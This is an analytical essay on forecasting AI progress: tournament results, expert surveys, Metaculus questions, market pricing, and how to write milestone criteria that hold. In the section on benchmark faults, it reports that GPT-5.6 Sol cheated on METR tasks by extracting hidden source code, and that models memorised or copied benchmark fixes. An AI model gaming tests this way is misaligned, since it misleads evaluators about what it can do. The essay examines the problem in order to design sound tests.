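Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Each row favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. The ratios multiply to about 65 to 1, but the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that, because improvements in the same kind of model drove all four outcomes. The experts' 8.6% for the IMO medal is close to Paul Christiano's 8%. On 12 July 2025, about a week before the medal announcements, the price on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* still implied only a 45% chance.

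The experts may have had better information rather than better judgment. In the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% around the time they were answering. Steinhardt suggests the experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time.

Experts may also tend to expect fast progress in their own field. Climate experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more. The same optimism would have made experts' forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

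Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other extending the current trend. These rules suited many of the questions, which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But assuming no change would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark, so a forecaster can have an excellent overall record and still do badly on AI.

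The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. It did not test whether more accurate participants gave earlier or later dates for AGI, so the result is not direct evidence about those dates. Luck may also have hidden a real correlation, since 38 questions spread over several fields are a noisy measure of skill.

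The best evidence of lasting forecasting skill covers periods much shorter than the almost 9,000 days until 2050. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026. In another Metaculus tournament that summer, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant margin (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). But these contests settle within months, so they don't yet show how well AI forecasts over longer periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes a similar point about ForecastBench, where the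 questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. The point is fair, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in making it.

In 2030, the philosopher Nick Bostrom will settle a somewhat longer-term question from the 2022 tournament by saying whether AGI exists. Experts gave a 9% chance that he would say yes, and superforecasters gave 1%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 1.09 to 1.

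### A standing panel

In June 2025 the institute began monthly surveys of a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because it surveys the same people each time and many of its questions have short deadlines, it can score their forecasts in a way that most surveys don't allow.

AI has already overtaken some of the panel's forecasts. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the best AI score would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast almost five years early.

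That surprise rests on only 15 problems, according to a note under the institute's post, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model does so by luck rises as companies test more models. The experts were probably too cautious, but one score on 15 problems isn't enough to tell by how much.

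The panel also forecast results from METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. In April 2026 the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. On this benchmark the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. They predicted that AI would reach eight hours by 2028, while the experts predicted 2030.

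Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts from a survey by the AI Digest website with results on five benchmarks, and most of the forecasts were close. They were made only one year ahead, and the forecasters may have learned from the surprises of 2022 and 2023.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

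The 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes AGI will arrive this century, and the experts' median view gives a 20% chance that it won't. An expert who held both median views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). If AGI does arrive, the experts' 75% point is 2065, which implies a 60% chance by then. The year by which AGI is more likely than not therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, perhaps in the late 2050s.

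The panel may also have disbanded before it can settle the question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project. If the project ends on schedule, the forecast can be scored by its own rules only if someone reconvenes the panellists to ask whether AGI has arrived.

The wording of another question has caused confusion. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. Its report at first wrongly treated the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Someone certain that progress will fall between slow and moderate could expect 70% of the panel to call it slow and 30% moderate, without thinking there is a 30% chance of moderate progress. The institute revised its report after readers complained. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*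 (2025) adds that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI, so a panellist who expected less had no suitable answer.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues began surveying machine-learning researchers in 2016, and some of the dates those researchers gave have passed. The median respondent expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but no robot did. The median forecast for AI to translate as well as an untrained bilingual person was 2024, which was roughly right, though nobody set a test that would give an exact date. The median forecast for AI to write a high-school history essay worthy of a good grade was 2026, and language models could do that by about 2023.

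The researchers predicted too late a date for essays and too early a date for laundry. These few cases can't establish an overall bias, and the choice of cases is misleading. A milestone with a median date of 2050 can't be late yet, but it may already have been reached. Grading only the dates that have passed will therefore miss some of the worst underestimates of AI progress.

*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compares a second survey, from 2019, with the first, from 2016. Researchers' date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, but their median year for human-level machine intelligence barely changed, from 2058 to 2060. Forty-nine people who had answered in 2016 gave usable answers again in 2019. Their combined date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to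 2076, though with so few people the change could be due to chance.

The two main surveys also used different definitions. The 2016 definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while the 2019 definition required them to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The second target is easier, so its forecast date should have been earlier if nothing else had changed. Either the researchers surveyed had become less optimistic about AGI, or they gave the definition little attention.

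How the researchers phrased the question mattered much more. They asked some people for the year by which machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and others for the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2019, people asked for years gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked for probabilities. A difference that large would turn a 40-year forecast into one of about 17 years. Sarma and colleagues estimated that such framing usually changes forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

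Zhang and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and taking the median of the curves' parameters. This assumes that machines will eventually reach the milestone, because the type of curve they used always reaches 100% eventually. It can't represent someone who thinks machines may never reach it. They acknowledge this limitation, which affects the distant dates more than the median date.

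The median date for high-level machine intelligence in Grace's 2023 survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median date for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. A change of framing can produce a 13-year shift, but Grace's team asked similar questions in both years, so wording is unlikely to explain this one. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a more likely cause.

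### Metaculus's two AGI questions

The crowd forecasts of AGI that people quote most come from two Metaculus questions. Each requires one system to pass four tests.

| "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound |
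| Score 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Match the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |

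On 26 July 2026, Metaculus forecasts put the weaker AGI system in August 2028 and the stronger one in October 2032, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. According to Sarma and colleagues, the estimated time to reach these thresholds had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025. The forecast for the stronger system was about 2033 in early 2026, so it had hardly moved by July despite rapid progress in AI. Forecasters may have already expected that progress, or they may think the model-car test will take longest to pass.

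A change in the median forecast doesn't show which forecasts were accurate. The forecasters who once put the stronger system 50 years away will have been badly wrong if it arrives in 2032, but today's forecasters will have been if it doesn't arrive until the 2070s. Neither question has resolved, and no forecast that strong AI would arrive by a given date has yet come true under criteria agreed in advance.

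The groups' dates are also far apart. Metaculus forecasters expect their stronger system about 15 years before the institute's superforecasters expect AGI. Metaculus's narrower definition explains some of the gap. People also choose whether to answer on Metaculus, and those who expect AGI soon may find the question more interesting. Metaculus did best in Steinhardt's 2023 comparison, which counts in its forecasters' favour, but that comparison covered two benchmarks over one year.

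There is much less forecasting data on brain emulation. By October 2025 Metaculus's question about the first emulated human brain had attracted less than a tenth as many forecasters as either AGI question. If their median date of 2073 is right, they won't be scored on it for almost half a century. David Dalrymple's two failed forecasts about the worm are among the few numerical emulation forecasts that can already be scored. A tournament on emulating worms, flies and mice would do more to test forecasters in this field than another question about humans.

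### What long contracts do to a price

Money staked in a long-running prediction market, like money deposited for a long bet, could earn more elsewhere. This can distort the market price even if the traders are excellent forecasters.

Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 30% chance, and everyone can earn 5% a year on other investments. A contract pays $1 after *T* years if the event happens. At a price of *p* dollars, buying it beats the other investment only if

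0.3/*p* > 1.05^*T*.

Betting against the event costs 1 − *p* and beats the other investment only if

0.7/(1 − *p*) > 1.05^*T*.

Between those two prices, nobody has a financial reason to trade.

| Years until settlement | Worth buying below | Worth betting against above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 33% |
| 5 | 24% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 57% |
| 20 | 11% | 74% |

The price has to stay close to 30% with one year to go, but with ten years to go it could be 20% or 55% and no trader would gain by correcting it. Letting traders sell early and earn a market return on their stakes, as Hanson proposed for long bets, would help here too. Metaculus avoids the problem by not asking for a stake, but this also means its forecasters lose no money if they leave an old answer unchanged.

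Some traders may also know the answer already. One entrant in Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU questions because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another reader of Steinhardt's post thought insiders should trade, because that would make the forecasts more accurate. A third replied that people given secret information owe it to their source not to use it. An accurate price on a question about the next model may therefore reflect leaked information more than skill at forecasting AI.

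Conditional questions, such as whether scientists will map a mouse brain if somebody pays for it, are also rare on prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives two reasons: they attract fewer customers than sports betting, and the exchange has to refund everyone if the condition is never met.

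## How criteria fail, and how to write one that holds

Every bet, tournament and market depends on somebody comparing a written milestone with what happened. The result can be misleading even when everyone is honest and the wording looked precise at the start.

### Faulty tests

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs it, warned on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the corrected version of 12 June, puts the share with errors at 42%. Of the 50 hardest problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven.

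If the answer key was wrong for all 19 of those, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62%. Nobody could then have reached a 90% milestone, and a sceptic who bet against it would have won no matter how good AI was at mathematics. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities, though some of the rise may come from the corrections.

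In SWE-bench Verified, AI systems try to fix 500 bugs from public software projects, and hidden tests check the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models could not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name.

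Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a programmer who solved only the sound ones would have scored about 84%. The best AI score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. AI may have been running out of problems it could fairly solve, but a doubter could have taken the slow rise as a sign that AI was levelling off.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a panel of engineers found 249. Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, and so help either side of a bet, because some of the hidden tests check too little and pass incomplete fixes. The best score had risen from 23.3% to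 80.3% in eight months, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks.

### Conditions that the wording leaves open

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so an AI has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Anyone who had bet that AI would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 this year would have won only under the second set-up.

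In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its reasoning after every move and eventually could no longer see its oldest moves. Preserving the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI thinks testers should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, replies that a plain interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with one.

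Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but it is a mistake to compare one kind of score with the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7% on that set-up, which is still a very large improvement.

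A rule about cheating can matter even more to METR's estimates of how long a software task AI can complete, here with 50% reliability. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% range |
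|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Part of the problem is that the test has too few hard tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the test's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. A milestone of 24 hours would be unmet under the standard rule and met under the other two. Naming the standard rule in advance would settle which result counts, but that result would depend heavily on chance because 24 hours lies well inside the first range.

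### Passing without the ability

Another fault of SWE-bench Verified is that its bugs come from public projects, so AI models may have been trained on the fixes. Better hidden tests would not solve this. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems, and all three reproduced details of some fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only one problem's ID, produced the new line of code and the exact line numbers of the change.

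OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a setting, "edit_only", that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The evidence only partly supports this conclusion, because it shows that models have memorized some fixes but not how much this raised their scores.

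A model can also copy during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ratings company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had taken solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A copied solution may work, but it doesn't show whether the model could have written it.

### Tests that nobody runs

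Metaculus's question about "weakly general AI" uses the Loebner Prize's silver medal as a standard. The medal was for a program that fooled half the judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 final, in which four judges each questioned a program and a person in four 25-minute rounds. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) attracted only five forecasters, and the site resolved it as "Ambiguous".

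Settling the question about "weakly general AI" will require judging whether a program would have won a contest that no longer exists. In December 2024, Metaculus' question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was closed and awaiting a verdict, with a forecast of 60% from 791 forecasters.

If nobody runs a test by the deadline, the outcome of a bet depends on its wording. The doubter wins by default if a program must *have passed*, but the believer can still win if experts may rule that a program *could have passed*. A conditional question avoids both results but may end without an answer. Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) asked what would happen "if such a test is conducted" by April 2023. Metaculus annulled the question, which had 162 forecasters.

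### Evidence in a company's hands

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI system that could work as a research intern, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the goal had been met "according to our measurements". The paper defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

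OpenAI chose the goal, collected the data and announced the result. To its credit, it also published a less flattering figure. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This fits a definition that allows human direction, but an outside judge might have limited how much help an intern can have.

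Outsiders can't examine the work sessions behind these figures. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 75%, though the true rate could be from 60% to 80%.

Outside testers may also depend on the company whose model they test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Sarma and colleagues add that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only on the day it announced a new model's score. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information, and that the public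 should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Public records are an alternative for some milestones. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, while 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Anyone can repeat that count without a company's permission. But the share may have risen partly because mathematicians became more willing to admit using AI.

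### Moving the goalposts

Believers often complain that sceptics dismiss each test once an AI has passed it. Scientific American once published a call for successors to the Turing test, including a fourth-grade biology exam and the Winograd Schema Challenge, a pronoun test of the kind Metaculus also uses. Language models can now answer both kinds of question, but few sceptics have changed their minds as a result.

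However, people can also learn from a pass that the task was a poor proxy. Suppose a sceptic thinks a system with real programming ability has a 90% chance of passing some test, and a system without it has a 5% chance. A pass then favours real ability by 18 to 1. If the sceptic learns that the answers were in the training data and raises the 5% to 60%, the same pass favours real ability by only 1.5 to 1. That revision is legitimate if the evidence of contamination is good, but it is an excuse if the sceptic's only reason for it is that the system passed.

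The timing of an objection helps to tell the two apart. ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it did not move the goalposts by repeating this after Astra scored 99.9%. It also admitted that it had been wrong to expect AI to need more moves than people even in games that it could solve. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize is already planning harder tests, which is fine, but someone who answers every pass by pointing to the next test is making a claim as hard to refute as a prediction that something will happen "eventually".

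Whether the objector had anything to gain also matters. OpenAI's models were scoring well on the coding benchmarks when it rejected them, so its complaint is more credible than the same one from a company with low scores. Believers also change criteria afterward, as defenders of the Human Brain Project did when they judged it by its infrastructure instead of the promised simulation.

The fairest rule is that both sides accept the result of the old test before either proposes a new one. The loser can pay and still argue that the underlying problem is unsolved, as Vitor could after losing his bet about image generators.

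### Drafting a criterion

The failures above are reasons to add four parts to the five that any checkable forecast needs.

| Part | What to write down | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What must happen, and whether one system must do all of it | Redefinition after the result |
| Data source | The publisher and the exact version of the test or series | A company grading itself |
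| Test conditions | Tools, time, money, number of attempts, human help and the penalty for cheating | Two scores for one system |
| Date | The deadline, and whether the test or its publication must meet it | Arguments about late results |
| Probability | One number from each side | "I did allow for that" |
| Judge | A named person or panel, and a substitute | Deadlock, or a loser who marks the result |
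| Close calls | A band around the pass mark, and what happens inside it | A verdict that depends on noise |
| Fallback | What happens if nobody runs the test or the source disappears | Victory by default |
| Stakes for belief | How each outcome would change the author's view | Excuses after the deadline |

A bet needs a rule for corrections to its data source. After Epoch AI's update, for example, a bet on FrontierMath could use either the original scores or the corrected ones. If the correction comes before the deadline, the corrected scores are usually the better choice, because both people wanted to know what AI can do, not whether an answer key had mistakes. Corrections after settlement should not reopen the bet, and the 2026 bet on economic growth has the same rule.

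It is harder to decide how much freedom to give the judge. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* lists principles that Shieber proposed for technology prizes, including that the public should be able to inspect the result and that judges should apply the spirit of the rules, not the letter. That flexibility suits a prize, whose sponsor wants to reward a real advance and reject a trick, but in a bet it gives the loser more to argue about. A compromise is to let the judge depart from the wording only for listed reasons, such as a proven leak of the answers, and to require a written explanation.

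People usually leave out the last part of the table, and simple arithmetic limits what they can honestly write there. Let *m* be the author's probability that the milestone will happen. Let *B* be their present belief in the larger claim, and let *B*₁ and *B*₀ be what that belief would become after success and after failure. Then

*B* = *mB*₁ + (1 − *m*)*B*₀.

If reaching a milestone would raise someone's confidence in a claim, missing it must lower that confidence. Paul Christiano forecast an 8% chance of a mathematics gold medal. If a medal would have raised his probability of transformative AI from 25% to 40%, the lack of one should have lowered it to about 24%. He could reasonably treat failure as almost uninformative because he expected it. Someone who gives a milestone a 70% chance can't do the same. If success would raise their belief from 40% to 50%, failure should lower it to about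 17%.

### Illustration: a ladder for the brain

The claim "the brain will be reverse-engineered within decades" has no test and no clear deadline. A believer could replace it with the following ladder of predictions. The dates and probabilities are only examples.

| Animal | Deadline | Chance, if the previous animal passed on time |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | End of 2032 | 60% |
| Fruit fly | End of 2040 | 50% |
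| Mouse | End of 2050 | 40% |

The pass test extends Jeff Kaufman's proposal for worms. An independent laboratory tosses a coin for each of 20 animals to decide which of two responses to teach it. A team scans the animals and builds a simulation of each one without learning the results of the coin tosses. To pass, the team must meet four conditions:

- At least 16 of the 20 simulations respond as their originals did.
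- The team repeats this with 20 new animals and a different kind of memory, which the laboratory does not announce in advance.
- The simulations can learn a new response in at most twice as many trials as living animals need.
- The team names the connections that store one of the memories, and the laboratory reverses the response in living animals by altering them.

A team that guessed would get 16 or more right about 0.6% of the time. If ten teams guessed, the chance that at least one would get 16 or more right is about 6%, which is why the test includes a second set. A single team would pass both sets by guessing less than once in 25,000 attempts. A method that reads each memory correctly 90% of the time would pass both sets about 92% of the time.

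Mapping forty mouse brains would be too expensive, at $4 billion even on the optimistic estimate of $100 million a map. The laboratory could instead teach five mice eight responses each, with a separate coin toss for every response, and still have two sets of 20.

A perfect simulation would fail this test if the living animals had not learned what they were taught. The laboratory should therefore check each animal before the scan and replace any that responds wrongly. It should also specify that modellers may use any published data about the species but no records of the training. The modellers must submit their finished simulations before the laboratory reveals the answers. A start-up could enter, but it would not hold the answers or announce its own success.

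The unannounced memory and the new learning make the test much harder to pass by copying a single synapse. The last condition is included because the original claim was about reverse-engineering, which takes understanding as well as accurate copying.

The forecast is most likely to fail because no team enters. The believer should therefore split the 60% for the worm into an 80% chance that a team enters in time and a 75% chance that it passes if it enters. If no team enters, the 60% forecast has failed and the 75% forecast is untested. A believer who later blames a lack of money will have to explain why they put the chance of a team entering at 80%.

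Multiplying the three probabilities in the table gives a 12% chance that all three animals will pass on time. Someone who accepts those figures can't be very confident about the human brain by 2060, though a late success with the mouse might still leave enough time. If the believer gives the human brain a 10% chance, and would raise this to 14% if the worm passes on time, they should write down now that they would lower it to 4% if the worm fails.

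### Illustration: three milestones for strong AI

Milestones for the claim "strong AI is near" need to address sceptics' usual objections: that test questions are not real work, that models have memorised the answers, and that people quietly help them with long tasks. In this example, a single AI system that the public can buy must pass all three tests, though not necessarily on the same day. The numbers are again invented.

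| Milestone | Deadline | Believer | Sceptic | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid office work | End of 2028 | 75% | 35% | Clients accept the AI's work at a rate no more than five percentage points below the rate for professionals |
| New skills | End of 2028 | 70% | 30% | The AI learns 16 of 20 new games and office programs with no more practice than the median person needs |
| Long projects | End of 2029 | 60% | 15% | The AI finishes 15 of 30 two-week projects without human help |

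For the office work, a testing organisation draws 400 jobs at random from many occupations. It gives half to the AI and half to professionals, and the clients don't know who did which. The five-point allowance accounts for chance. If clients would accept 80% of the work from either source in the long run, an AI that had to at least match the professionals in the sample would fail nearly half the time. With the allowance, it would pass about nine times in ten. If the AI falls between five and eight points behind, the organisation tests another 400 jobs and combines the results.

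Before using a task, the organisation has two qualified people try it and drops it if neither succeeds. This would probably have caught the coding problem with the unmentioned function name, because a person could not have guessed the name either. The tasks must also be newer than the AI system, so that no solution can be in its training data.

The developer may choose the set-up, including any memory features, but must fix it before seeing the tasks. The system gets one attempt at each task, which must cost no more than a professional would charge. If the system tries to read hidden answers, that attempt counts as a failure. The score that includes these failures decides the result, but the organisation also publishes the score without those attempts so readers can see how much the rule mattered.

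To make sure somebody runs the tests, the believer and the sceptic deposit the cost in advance and name a second testing organisation in case the first closes. The testers buy access like any other customer and need nobody's approval to publish. This excludes systems that a company keeps for its own use, which slightly favours the sceptic. The believer should allow for that in the probabilities, because accepting the company's own report would bring back the problem of the research intern.

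Both people also write down what they will concede. If at least two milestones fail, the believer will make their median date for strong AI ten years later. If all three pass, the sceptic will give at least even odds that strong AI will arrive within five years. None of the milestones involves physical work, so a sceptic who thinks general intelligence requires manual skill should ask now for a fourth that tests it.
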